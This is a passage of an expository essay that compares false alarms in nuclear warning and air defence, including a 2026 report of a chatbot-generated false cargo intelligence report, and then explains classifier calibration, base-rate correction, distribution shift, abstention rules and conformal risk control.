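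In 1995, the officers learned more by watching the same radar for longer, as the Americans had done with the training launches in March 1980. No second sensor settled whether the alarm was real. But the margin was two minutes, and a government office already had the information that would have prevented the alarm.

### When crews fired

On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport used by both airliners and military planes. The crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter and shot it down with missiles, killing all 290 people on board.

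The US Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that the captain, Will Rogers, had about three minutes and 40 seconds between first hearing of the possible threat and deciding to fire. Crew members told him the plane was descending towards the ship, but the ship's recorded data showed it climbing and sending a civilian identification code. Fogarty thought stress and expectation might have led the crew to misread their screens.

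Rogers had planned to fire when the plane was 20 nautical miles away, but he waited until it was about 10. In that time the ship repeatedly warned the plane by radio, but mostly on a military frequency that an airliner could not receive. The pilots' failure to reply was therefore very weak evidence that they were hostile. Nobody corrected the mistake about the altitude, so the delay used up half the remaining distance without improving the decision.

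Rogers's reluctance to wait any longer is understandable. Fourteen months earlier, in the same waters, the frigate *Stark* had failed to defend itself against an Iraqi jet, whose missiles killed 37 sailors. If *M* (for a missed attack) is roughly 37 lives and *A* (for a false alarm) is 290, the threshold for firing is 290/327, or about 89%. This calculation counts only deaths, and a worse hit on the *Vincennes* could have killed far more than 37 people. Even so, a warship's crew may reasonably fire at a level of confidence that would be far too low for launching nuclear missiles.

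In 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft during the invasion of Iraq, a British Tornado on 23 March and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April. All three airmen died. The British inquiry into the Tornado found that the battery's computer had classified it as a missile that homes in on radars. The plane's identification system was probably not working. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew lacked the wider picture of air traffic that other units had.

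The crew had about a minute to decide. According to the inquiry, if they had delayed firing, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado when its flight path changed. But the crew believed a missile was heading for them, and their training had not focused on recognising false alarms.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found in a review that Patriot operated largely automatically and that crews learned to trust its software. The board also pointed to a base-rate problem. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Iraq carried out nine ballistic missile attacks. A system that mistook one sortie in 4,000 for a missile would have raised about ten false alarms, slightly more than the nine real attacks.

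On 8 January 2020, hours after Iran had fired missiles at American forces in Iraq, an Iranian air defence unit near Tehran shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752, killing 176 people. Iran's accident investigators reported that the unit had not realigned its radar after moving, so the radar's bearings were off by more than 100 degrees. The airliner was climbing away from Tehran's airport but appeared to be flying towards the city.

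The operator was supposed to get permission before firing. He tried to report the target, but the message did not get through, and he fired anyway, about a minute after detecting the plane. Canada's investigation found no evidence that the attack was premeditated, but it criticised Iran for leaving its airspace open to airliners while its air defences were on high alert. Closing the airspace for a few hours would have been a reversible precaution, and it would have removed nearly all the civilian planes that could be shot down by mistake.

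### A false cargo report in 2026

A more recent case involved a chatbot. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), a CNN article citing four anonymous sources, reported that the US military had prepared to intercept a Chinese ship in the Middle East in spring 2026, during the war with Iran. An intelligence report had identified the ship's cargo as components for nuclear weapons.

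*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) summarizes CNN's story about an analyst at Special Operations Command who asked a chatbot about intelligence related to a Chinese ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and got the cargo wrong. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military. Aircraft were already in the air and an armed team was preparing to board when officials looked at the underlying intelligence and stopped the operation.

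One of CNN's sources called the report "entirely false" and said it had "almost started a war". The claim about war is one anonymous person's opinion, and boarding a ship is far less serious than a nuclear exchange. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN, and The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) reports that US Central Command did not immediately comment. CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying.

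If the account is right, the second use of AI may have done as much harm as the first. It added no evidence, but it made one chatbot's guess look like the work of an intelligence service. A fluent report in the usual format gives readers no obvious sign that it is wrong. In 1980, by contrast, the nonsense on the screens helped people spot the fault, because 220 missiles could not have landed unnoticed.

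Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, stresses that all this happened under direct human supervision. The analyst chose the question, received the answer and sent out the report. A human in that position is a second source only if they check the evidence themselves, as the officials eventually did.

### The eight cases compared

| Case | Time available | Independent evidence | Was there a hold? |
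|---|---|---|---|
| US, November 1979 | Up to 30 minutes, less for missiles from submarines | Satellites and radars showed nothing | Yes. Officers conferred, and fighters and a command plane took off. |
| US, June 1980 | The same | Sensors showed nothing, and the command posts' screens disagreed | Yes. Bomber crews started their engines and waited. |
| Soviet Union, September 1983 | Up to 30 minutes | Little at first, because radars could not see beyond the horizon | Yes, but it depended on Petrov's judgement. |
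| Russia, January 1995 | 10 minutes, of which tracking took 8 | No second sensor, and Norway's notice never reached the military | Yes. Forces went on alert while the radar tracked the rocket. |
| Iran Air 655, 1988 | 3 minutes 40 seconds | The ship's own data showed a climbing airliner, but the crew misread them | Partly. The captain waited and the ship sent radio warnings. |
| Patriot, 2003 (Tornado) | About 1 minute | The battery lacked the wider air picture | No. The crew could have delayed, but nothing required it. |
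| Ukraine International 752, 2020 | About 1 minute | None that reached the operator | Only on paper. The operator fired without permission. |
| Chinese ship, 2026 | No known deadline | The underlying intelligence, once officials checked it | Apparently not by design. Officials checked during the preparations. |

The crews that fired had less time than anyone else in the table. But the officers in November 1979 noticed that something was wrong within a minute, about as long as the Patriot crew had, because they already had a separate source of data in front of them. The crew of the *Vincennes* had several minutes and the correct altitude on board, but no one had the job of comparing that altitude with what the captain was hearing.

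So a hold needs something to check and someone to check it. It must also work when communications fail, as the 2020 case shows. A rule that requires permission to fire is only useful if silence means "don't fire", but in 2020 the operator took silence to mean that the decision was his.

The nuclear commanders could also protect their forces without hurting anyone, by starting engines or getting aircraft off the ground, and still retaliate later. A Patriot crew that believes a missile is about to hit its radar has few such options, so its choice is much closer to either firing or dismissing the alarm.

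American crews could switch off their engines after a false alarm, but starting them could still provoke a Soviet reaction that the crews could not undo. Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, wrote to Carter that the November alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger". Journalists later asked the Pentagon whether Soviet officers might see American forces going on alert and respond in kind, setting off a chain reaction. An unnamed official could only hope that the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones.

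### How close did the American alarms come to war?

Hart and Goldwater denied that the June 1980 alarms had brought the United States "close to unleashing nuclear war". They found that the computers had failed, but that people had recognised the errors and prevented any irrevocable reaction. Huessy uses their findings in *Reviewing a 1980 SASC Report* to dispute the claim that false warnings nearly led to war. The GAO thought the false messages had "nearly caused an international crisis", a weaker claim than nearly causing a war. Kimball ranks the 1979 alarm among the most dangerous of the nuclear age.

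The most dramatic evidence of danger is a story told by Robert Gates, who was on the National Security Council staff at the time and later ran the CIA. In his account, Odom woke the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then rang back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced the United States had to retaliate. He was a minute from calling the president when Odom rang a third time to say other warning systems showed no launches.

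Gates dates the call to November 1979, but Kimball dates it to 3 June 1980. The June date fits better, because that alarm began at 2:26 a.m. in Washington and SAC's screen soon showed 2,020 missiles. Odom's notes, published much later, raise doubts about whether the call took place as Brzezinski described it. If it did, Brzezinski, the president's closest security adviser, believed the attack was real after the command posts had decided that the data were wrong. Even then, the next step was a telephone call, and Carter would have heard from officers who did not believe the warning.

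The two sides partly answer different questions. Hart and Goldwater asked how many more things would have had to go wrong that night before anyone launched a missile, and concluded that many would. The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose criticism the 2012 National Security Archive account summarises, asked what the same fault might have done in worse circumstances. Officers might have been more nervous during a crisis, or a simultaneous Soviet missile test might have appeared to confirm the attack.

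Hart and Goldwater's figures allow a rough estimate of the chance of such a coincidence. The sensors picked up 147 possible threats in eighteen months, or about 26,000 half-hours. If those detections came at random, the chance that one would begin during a given half-hour false alarm was about 1 in 180. Most would not have looked like a raid by 200 or 2,000 missiles, so the chance of a convincing confirmation was smaller. But the detections would not come at random in a crisis, because the Soviet military might well be moving or testing its missiles.

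The estimate supports the senators about that night in June. It is less reassuring over many years, because NORAD officials thought that computer or communications faults sent out false information two or three times a year. The consequences of a false warning would also depend on how commanders planned to respond. Bruce Blair argued that safeguards weakened in the late 1970s, when American war plans began to include the option of launching missiles while an attack was still on its way.

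After the November 1979 false alarm, Brown privately told Carter that the system had corrected its errors before they could spread dangerously. By June 1980, he considered the situation "very serious" and had less confidence in the computers, but he still trusted the human safeguards to prevent an irreversible mistake. That judgment seems about right for the alarms that actually happened. It is harder to be confident about the next one. The people were so reliable partly because the sensors were working and contradicted the false attacks, and that might not be true next time.

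### The cases that stay secret

Brown also advised fixing the problems "with a minimum of publicity", and governments have mostly followed that policy. The public did not learn of the May 1980 alarm until 2012, and the records of Odom's early call in October 1979 came out only in 2022. Some alarms left no record, because before June 1980 NORAD did not track false data caused by its own computers and communications equipment. Even so, the American record is unusually open, and nobody outside the Russian government knows how many alarms like Petrov's there have been.

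Secrecy makes false alarms look rarer than they are, but its effect on estimates of the danger is less clear. If most of the hidden alarms were trivial, the famous ones make the typical case seem more alarming than it was. But the worst cases may still be unknown if governments hide the most embarrassing ones most carefully.

The comparison between holding fire and firing is also distorted because some cases are more likely to become known. Shooting down an airliner leaves bodies and wreckage, so an inquiry usually follows. When a radar crew waits another thirty seconds and an unknown blip turns out to be an airliner, there is often nothing to investigate. Tactical crews may therefore hold fire correctly far more often than the three shootdowns suggest. Nuclear alarms have the opposite bias, because a false alarm that started a nuclear war might leave few survivors to record it.

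The attack that killed the sailors on the *Stark* was real, but all eight alarms in the table were false. Someone who studied only those eight cases would conclude that waiting is always right, because waiting does no harm when there is no attack.

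## Whether a classifier's confidence holds on unfamiliar inputs

In June 1980, officers could tell that a computer was wrong partly because the numbers on the screens were absurd. A modern warning system might use a *classifier*, a program that assigns each input to a category and usually gives a probability. An officer who sees "attack, 99%" would not have that clue. The figure is useful only if the classifier is calibrated, and a real attack would probably be unlike anything in its training data.

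### Measuring calibration

A *reliability diagram* compares confidence with accuracy. Testers sort a classifier's predictions into groups by confidence, such as 80–90%, and plot each group's accuracy against its average confidence. The points lie on the diagonal if the classifier is calibrated and below it if the classifier is overconfident.

*Expected calibration error* (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, with each group weighted by its size:

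ECE = Σ (*n<sub>m</sub>* / *N*) × |accuracy<sub>*m*</sub> − confidence<sub>*m*</sub>|,

where *n<sub>m</sub>* is the number of predictions in group *m* and *N* is the total. Suppose a classifier makes 600 predictions at 95% confidence and gets 90% of them right, and 400 at 70% confidence and gets 70% right. Its ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.03, or three percentage points. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, warn that the result depends on where testers draw the boundaries between groups, a choice they rarely justify.

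A worse problem for rare events is that an average over all cases hardly changes when the classifier gets the rare ones wrong. Suppose a classifier examines 100,000 cases. It labels 99,990 of them as harmless with 100% confidence and is right every time. It labels the other ten as attacks with 99% confidence, and all ten are false alarms. Its expected calibration error (ECE) is 10/100,000 × 0.99, or about 0.0001, which is nearly perfect.

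A classifier that cannot detect attacks can score even better. Suppose ten of the 100,000 cases are real attacks, and the classifier calls every case harmless with 99.99% confidence. It is right 99.99% of the time, so its ECE is exactly zero.

Testers can expose the first classifier by checking calibration for the attack class separately. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) calls calibration for each class "classwise calibration". The second classifier could still pass this check, because it gives every case a 0.01% probability of attack, and 0.01% of the cases are attacks. Testers would also have to count how many real attacks it detected.

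Even then, ten alarms are too few to test a high threshold. A classifier whose alarms are true only 74% of the time has about a 5% chance of getting ten in a row right. By the rule of three, it would take about 300 alarms without a false one to show that at least 99% are true, and there are no records of that many nuclear attacks.

### Correcting for a different base rate

Because real attacks are so scarce, developers might train a classifier on data in which half the cases are attacks. Its probabilities will then be far too high in use. In *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker proposed a simple correction, which can be written in odds:

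corrected odds = classifier's odds × (odds of the event in use ÷ odds of the event in the training data).

The correction for a change in base rates applies Bayes' rule twice, as the derivation in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021) shows. Dividing the classifier's odds by the prior odds in the training data gives the likelihood ratio, and multiplying that ratio by the prior odds in the new setting gives the correct odds there.

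Suppose a classifier trained on equal numbers of attacks and false alarms gives an alarm a 99% probability of being real, or odds of 99 to 1. The missile-warning system in the earlier example had about 7,800 false alarms for each real one. Corrected for that ratio, the odds are 99 to 7,800, so the probability of an attack is about 1.3%.

Tasche (2025), in *Recalibrating Binary Probabilistic Classifiers*, gives the same correction in probabilities. If the classifier's output is *s*, and the base rate was *b* in the training data and is *r* in use, the corrected probability is

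(*r*/*b*)*s* / [(*r*/*b*)*s* + ((1 − *r*)/(1 − *b*))(1 − *s*)].

Credit analysts often use this formula to adjust estimates of how likely borrowers are to default. It assumes that only the mix of cases has changed, so real attacks and false alarms must each look like their counterparts in the training data. It also assumes that the classifier was already calibrated. If only 95% of the training cases it scored at 99% were attacks, the odds were 19 to 1, and the corrected probability should be about 0.24%, a fifth of the figure above. The user also has to know the new base rate, and nobody knows the base rate for a nuclear attack.

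The correction never changes the order in which a classifier ranks cases from least to most likely, so it cannot help a classifier that fails to tell them apart. *MASH-Bench* (2026) reports an extreme case from tests of classifiers that estimate the risk of mass shootings. On data from one source, the classifiers correctly identified none of the cases in the highest risk category. They still found none after the researchers applied the correction with the true base rate, which nobody would know in practice.

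### Other ways the data can change

*Distribution shift* is any difference between the data used to build a model and the data it receives in use. *Shift Happens* (2021) distinguishes between changes in the base rate, changes in the inputs, and changes in what the same inputs mean. Evidence can also be missing, and these problems need different remedies.

| What changes | Example | Does the base-rate correction help? | Can a check on the inputs detect it? |
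|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Attacks become more likely in a crisis but look the same | Yes, if someone knows the new rate | Not from a single case |
| Inputs | Sunlight reflects off clouds at an unusual angle | No | Sometimes |
| Meaning of the inputs | A simulated attack reaches live screens | No | No |
| Available evidence | The target is still beyond the radar's horizon | No | Yes, if the system records what each sensor can see |

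When a sensor stops reporting for reasons unrelated to an attack, its silence has a likelihood ratio of 1. The probability of an attack should then depend on the base rate and the remaining sensors, and a classifier whose confidence relied on the missing sensor should become less confident.

### What happens to confidence under shift

*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019), an influential early study, tested image classifiers on pictures blurred or otherwise distorted in 16 ways, each at five levels of intensity. On a set of small photographs, an ordinary neural network had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.127 for the median distortion and at least 0.288 for the worst quarter of distortions.

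They also tested *temperature scaling*, a common remedy that makes all of a classifier's probabilities more or less extreme by an amount chosen on held-out data. It reduced the median ECE to 0.049, but the worst quarter still had an ECE of at least 0.180. An *ensemble*, which here averaged the predictions of ten separately trained networks, did better, with a median ECE of 0.037 and at least 0.110 in the worst quarter. Good calibration on familiar data did not usually carry over to shifted data.

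Inputs from entirely new categories were harder still. In one test, researchers trained classifiers to recognise ten classes of bacteria from their DNA, then tested them on a mix of DNA from those ten classes and 60 others. Even the best method was right less than 65% of the time when it was at least 90% confident.

These networks were small by current standards, but newer methods have similar trouble. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) tested 12 methods on seven engineering datasets. Each method predicts a range that should contain the true value 95% of the time. The tests started with data like the training data, then used moderately different data, and finally used conditions largely or wholly absent from the training data.

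On familiar data, the *conformal* methods, which use held-out cases to set the width of their ranges, succeeded at least 94.6% of the time on every dataset. Under the hardest shift, the 11 methods that always gave a range had average success rates between 40% and 75%, while the twelfth usually gave none.

In one of the failures, the researchers trained models to predict how much heating a building needs, using designs with windows up to a certain size, then tested them on designs with larger windows. Models based on decision trees treat any larger window like the largest one in their training data, so they predicted too little heating, and their ranges contained the true value only 2–4% of the time. Conformal calibration could not fix this because it had set the width of the ranges using buildings that the trees already predicted well.

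An air-quality sensor failed in a less obvious way. Nearly all its winter readings were within the range of its earlier ones, but the season and the sensor's ageing had changed how the readings related to the true level of carbon monoxide. In each month from December to March, the ranges one method predicted contained the true level only 69–74% of the time. The error was visible only because a more accurate instrument beside the sensor provided a check, as the satellites and radars did in November 1979.

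*Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (Ortiz, 2026) examines how removing evidence affects a model's confidence. Ortiz asked Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older Google model, 300 multiple-choice questions about videos, first with up to 18 frames from each video and then with six. The model's average stated confidence barely fell, from 0.832 to 0.804. Ortiz concludes that the model does not detect when it lacks evidence.

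That result is weaker than it looks, because the error rate rose only from 23.6% to 27.4%. The missing frames were mostly unnecessary, so a small drop in confidence was about right. A second test is more convincing. When Ortiz removed the second half of each video, accuracy fell from 82.4% to 77.3%, but the model's average probability for its chosen answer fell only from 0.871 to 0.861. The gap between confidence and accuracy nearly doubled, from about five percentage points to nine. Removing the first half had a similar effect. This is a real but modest failure in a single model.

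### Language models' stated confidence

Someone using a language model to assess an alarm can ask how confident it is. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*. The models' average stated confidence was 88%, but they answered only 79% of the questions correctly.

The models were most overconfident on hard questions and often underconfident on easy ones, a pattern psychologists also find in people. In one test, a model guessed the age at which a person would die from their sex and current age, then estimated the chance that its guess was within a given margin. Official life tables supplied the true chance. When the margin was one year, the models estimated a 34.2% chance of success on average, but the true chance was 9.6%. If the pattern holds for warning systems, stated confidence will be least reliable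 on difficult alarms, where it matters most.

Some newer models do considerably better. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models using the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). Lower scores are better, and guessing at random among four options with 25% confidence scores 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about the same as a person with internet access and one minute per question. But five of the models did worse than random guessing at 25% confidence.

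Models from different companies can also differ sharply in calibration on the same task. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, had six models answer questions from a folder of financial documents. When the folder held only relevant documents, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol gave at least 90% confidence for all 123 of its answers, and 83% were right. Anthropic's Fable 5 was almost perfectly calibrated on the answers it gave with at least 90% confidence. When Sánchez added irrelevant documents, Fable 5's answers at that confidence level had an average confidence of 93.5% and an accuracy of 88.9%. The test had only 41 questions, each asked three times. The automatic marking also rejected some correct answers, so the models were probably less overconfident than measured.

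Overconfidence is easier to correct than confidence that is unrelated to accuracy. *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (2026) found that on very hard biomedical questions, models were about as likely to be more confident in a wrong answer as in a right one, which lowering all the probabilities cannot fix. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six leading models on the narrow task of judging an author's age. For five of them, stated confidence either was unrelated to accuracy or was higher when they were less accurate.

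Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that training on human feedback can make a model more accurate but worse calibrated. They reviewed public reports on nine recent model families and found no calibration results. Developers can also train for calibration directly, and *CALIBER* (2026) found that the gains from doing so on mathematics problems partly carried over to other kinds of question. Because results vary this much, a good calibration score on one task is weak evidence of good calibration on another, especially one as unusual as a nuclear alarm.

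### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

An *out-of-distribution detector* is meant to identify inputs on which a classifier is unreliable. The simplest kind flags an input when the classifier's highest probability is low. Others flag inputs on which several networks give different predictions, or use a separate model trained to distinguish new inputs from the training data. Developers can also train a detector on examples of unfamiliar inputs.

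All of these can fail. Ovadia and colleagues found that most methods gave highly confident answers on some entirely unfamiliar data, which a detector looking for low confidence would miss. *Trust Issues* (2020) reports a similar result for medical records. Disagreement between networks is useful only if they make different mistakes. In the engineering benchmark, networks in an ensemble disagreed more where their errors were larger, but not by enough. Under the hardest shift, their ranges contained the true value only 60% of the time. A detector trained on known kinds of unfamiliar input may miss a new kind.

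The sunlight on clouds that triggered the Soviet satellites' false alarm in 1983 was an unfamiliar input. A detector might have flagged it from the raw sensor data, but would have had much less information if it received only the processed report of a missile launch.

If a detector flags an input as unfamiliar, that is a reason to distrust the classifier's probability and look for other evidence. Even a correct flag doesn't show that the alarm is false, because a real mass attack would be unfamiliar too. If a detector flagged 90% of real attacks and 5% of false alarms, for example, a flag would multiply the odds of an attack by 18, and dismissing flagged alarms would discard nine out of ten real attacks.

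A detector for unfamiliar inputs would probably not have flagged the false alarm of November 1979, because the simulated attack looked just like what the system was built to find. Lawal and colleagues point out that a check on the inputs cannot detect a shift that leaves the inputs unchanged. The simulation differed from a real attack in where the data came from, so a label on every test message would have helped.

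### Training on simulated attacks

With no real nuclear attacks to learn from, developers have to rely partly on simulations. Satellites and radars observe missile tests and space launches, so a classifier can learn from real data what a single launch looks like. Developers need simulations mainly to show what an attack by many missiles would look like, and simulations can easily supply the hundreds of examples that a calibration test requires.

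But such a test shows only that the classifier is calibrated for the simulator's attacks. Lawal and colleagues found a similar problem with aircraft engine data. When they calibrated one method on engines outside its training data, its ranges contained the true value for new engines 96% of the time. The figure fell to 90% when they calibrated it on engines already in the training data, and for the worst-predicted group of readings it fell from 90% to 78%. Testing a classifier on new runs of the simulator used to train it could hide errors in the same way. A better test would use a simulator built by another team, with different assumptions about how an enemy would attack.

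The simulations also need realistic false alarms. Suppose every simulated attack produces a certain signal, but only one in 1,000 simulated false alarms does. The signal's likelihood ratio is then 1,000. If a cause nobody modelled makes one in 100 real false alarms produce the same signal, the true ratio is about 100, and the classifier's odds of an attack are about ten times too high. Developers can add sunlight on clouds, faulty chips and scientific rockets to the simulator, but the next false alarm may have a cause nobody has thought of.

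Lawal and colleagues recommend using known physical constraints for predictions outside the training data. A warning system could likewise reject reports of missiles on impossible trajectories. This check would not catch a realistic simulation that leaked into the live system. A classifier trained on simulated attacks might even be more confident about the leaked simulation than about a real attack, because the simulation would look more like its training examples.

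## Letting a classifier decline to decide

In *selective prediction*, or *abstention*, a classifier answers only when it is likely enough to be right. If an input is too unfamiliar or doubtful, it returns "don't know". Declining is a kind of hold, because someone else must then deal with the case.

*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two reasons for a classifier to decline. An input can be ambiguous, because similar cases have turned out both ways, or novel, because the training data contained little like it. The oldest and simplest rule for declining deals only with ambiguity.

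### Chow's rule

Suppose declining costs a fixed amount *d*, whether or not the event is real. As before, acting has an expected loss of (1 − *p*)*A*, and dismissing has an expected loss of *pM*. Declining is better than dismissing when *d* < *pM*, and better than acting when *d* < (1 − *p*)*A*. Solving each inequality for *p* gives three ranges:

- dismiss if *p* is below *d*/*M*;
- decline if *p* is between *d*/*M* and 1 − *d*/*A*;
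- act if *p* is above 1 − *d*/*A*.

This is Chow's rule, after C. K. Chow, who derived it for pattern recognition systems and treated all errors as equally costly. The version with separate costs appears in Hu (2011), in *What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?*

If *A* and *M* are both 1,000 and *d* is 20, the classifier should dismiss the alarm when *p* is below 0.02, act when *p* is above 0.98, and decline in between. At *p* = 0.5, acting and dismissing each have an expected loss of 500, so declining is much better, with a loss of 20. Dismissing is better than declining at *p* = 0.01, because its expected loss is only 10.

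Declining is the best choice at some probabilities only if *d*/*M* is less than 1 − *d*/*A*, which rearranges to *d* < *AM*/(*A* + *M*). Here the limit is 500. If *d* is higher, the classifier should always answer, using the single threshold for acting or dismissing.

Each edge of the range depends on the loss from only one of the two errors. If the loss from acting on a false alarm is 99,000 and the other figures stay the same, the upper edge rises to 0.9998 and the lower edge stays at 0.02. The lower edge matters more for rare events. In the earlier missile-warning example, a single satellite alarm had a 1 in 7,800 chance of being real. With *d* = 20, that alarm justifies a hold only if the loss from missing a real attack is more than 156,000.

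*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the rule requires only the range *p* falls in, not its exact value. In this example, a classifier that gives 0.4 when the true probability is 0.7 still leads to the same decision. Errors near the edges of a range can change the decision. If the classifier gives 0.99 when the true probability is 0.95, the rule leads to acting, with an expected loss of 50 instead of the 20 from declining. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes separate thresholds for each category.

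### Choosing an error rate instead of a price

It is often hard to quantify the harm done when a classifier declines to decide. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) gives the example of an autopilot that disengages and hands control to the driver. Geifman and El-Yaniv instead let the user choose a tolerable error rate, and try to answer as many cases as possible without exceeding it.

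A *risk–coverage curve* shows the trade-off between answering more cases and making fewer errors. Testers let the classifier answer only the cases where its confidence is above a threshold. *Coverage* is the share of cases it answers, and *risk* is the error rate among those answers. Lowering the threshold raises coverage and usually raises risk too.

How many errors a classifier avoids by declining cases depends on how well its confidence measure separates right answers from wrong ones. Geifman and El-Yaniv compared two measures for a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. One was the network's highest output probability, and the other was how much its output varied when parts of the network were randomly switched off. When the network answered only the 60% of cases it was most confident about, its error rate on those cases was 10% with the first measure and above 20% with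 the second.

Their algorithm guarantees an error rate by trying a series of thresholds on a labelled sample. For each one, it counts how many cases the classifier answers and how many of those answers are wrong, then calculates the highest true error rate that could plausibly have produced so few errors. It searches for the most permissive threshold that keeps this upper limit below the target. Trying several thresholds makes it more likely that one will pass by luck, so the algorithm applies a stricter standard to each.

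They tested this on small photographs in ten categories, with a network that was right 93.5% of the time. They asked for an error rate of at most 1%, with 99.9% confidence, and used about 5,000 labelled photographs to set the threshold. The network then answered 79% of a separate set of photographs and got 0.92% of those answers wrong. A large enough sample is hard to get for rare events. Even if the classifier made no errors, the algorithm would need about 940 answered cases to guarantee an error rate of at most 1% with that confidence.

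In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) measure how far a classifier falls short of ideal abstention. Suppose a classifier is right in 80% of all cases. With an ideal ranking, it would answer every case it gets right before any it gets wrong, so it would make no errors unless it answered more than 80% of cases. Real classifiers do worse because some cases are inherently unpredictable, the model is too simple, its confidence ranks the cases badly, or the sample is small. Imperfect training and distribution shift widen the gap.

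Recalibration does little to close this gap. If it makes every probability less extreme but keeps the cases in the same order, the classifier answers the same cases at any given coverage. Temperature scaling can reorder cases slightly when there are more than two categories, but in Rabanser and Papernot's tests it left the gap largely unchanged. Averaging five networks helped more because it changed the order. Recalibration is still useful for Chow's rule, which compares the probability with fixed thresholds.

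### Guarantees about averages

*Conformal risk control* can limit other kinds of loss, such as the share of real events that a system dismisses. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, start with a setting that makes the system more or less cautious, and *n* labelled cases for calibration. They choose the least cautious setting for which

(total loss on the calibration cases + *B*) / (*n* + 1) ≤ *α*,

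where *B* is the largest possible loss on one case and *α* is the target. Adding *B* amounts to assuming that the next case will go as badly as possible. The expected loss on the next case is then at most *α*.

Suppose every calibration case is a real attack, and the loss is 1 if the system dismisses it and 0 otherwise. With 999 attacks and a target of 1%, the system may dismiss at most nine of them. With fewer than 99 attacks, even dismissing none of them is not enough, because 1/(*n* + 1) is above 1%. The method then falls back on the most cautious setting, in which the system never dismisses anything.

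The proof requires the calibration cases and the new case to be *exchangeable*, meaning that each was equally likely to be the new one. It also requires that extra caution never increase the loss on any case. A loss that counts dismissed attacks meets this requirement, but the error rate among answered cases does not. If a classifier answers 100 cases and gets five wrong, its error rate is 5%. If a stricter threshold removes 20 correct answers, the rate rises to 6.25%.

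Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, derives a weaker guarantee for this case. The guarantee depends on how far the threshold would move if one calibration case were removed. With about 1,000 cases and a 1% target, if the largest such move passes five other cases on average, the error rate is guaranteed to be at most about 2%. Angelopoulos expects the threshold to move little when confidence ranks the cases reasonably well.

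These guarantees hold only on average, and *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) notes that the average is taken over both the new case and the choice of calibration data. An unlucky calibration set can therefore give a higher loss. Angelopoulos and colleagues used their method to limit the share of each polyp that a model missed in gut images, with a target of 10%. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the average share missed was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points, so many splits must have exceeded the target.

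An average error rate over all cases can also hide total failure on the rare ones. The earlier classifier that called all 100,000 cases harmless, including ten real attacks, would meet a target error rate of 0.1% without declining any cases.

Srivastava and Kassetty (2026) found a milder version of this problem in real data. In *Abstention Spends Its Budget on Local Label Variance More Than on Novelty*, they trained models to predict whether molecules can pass from the blood into the brain. For each molecule, a conformal method listed one or both possible answers, and the list was supposed to include the right one at least 90% of the time. In a test without shift, the list included the right answer for 93% of all molecules but only 79% of those in the rarer category.

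The usual remedy is to calibrate each category separately. In another of their tests, this raised the figure for the rarer category from 87% to 94%, but the method listed both answers more often, which amounts to declining to decide. Separate calibration also needs enough examples of the rare category, and for nuclear attacks there are none.

### Handing the case to a person

Chow's rule applies the same penalty to every declined case, although the person who receives it may be good at some cases and bad at others. In *learning to defer*, developers collect cases where they know the correct answer, the model's answer and the person's answer, and train the system to predict whether the model or the person will do better on a new case. The system hands the case over when the person's expected loss, plus a penalty for using the person's time, is lower than the model's expected loss.

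Suppose *A* and *M* are both 1,000 and the model estimates a 10% chance that an alarm is real, so dismissing it has an expected loss of 100. Under Chow's rule with *d* = 20, the model would decline to decide. But if an officer gets 15% of such cases wrong and using the officer's time adds a loss of 20, handing the case over has an expected loss of 170, so it would be better to let the model dismiss the alarm.

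The method assumes that the person will judge new cases as accurately as old ones, which is doubtful if the old ones were drills and the new one is a war. It also works best when the person and the model make different mistakes. *SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that cheap models that choose between fixed options tend to fail on the same items as the more expensive language models meant to judge the difficult cases.

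| Method | What it provides | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Chow's rule | The lowest expected loss | Correct probabilities and known values of *A*, *M* and *d* |
| Geifman and El-Yaniv's algorithm | An error rate among answered cases below the target, with high probability | Independent cases from the same source as the labelled sample |
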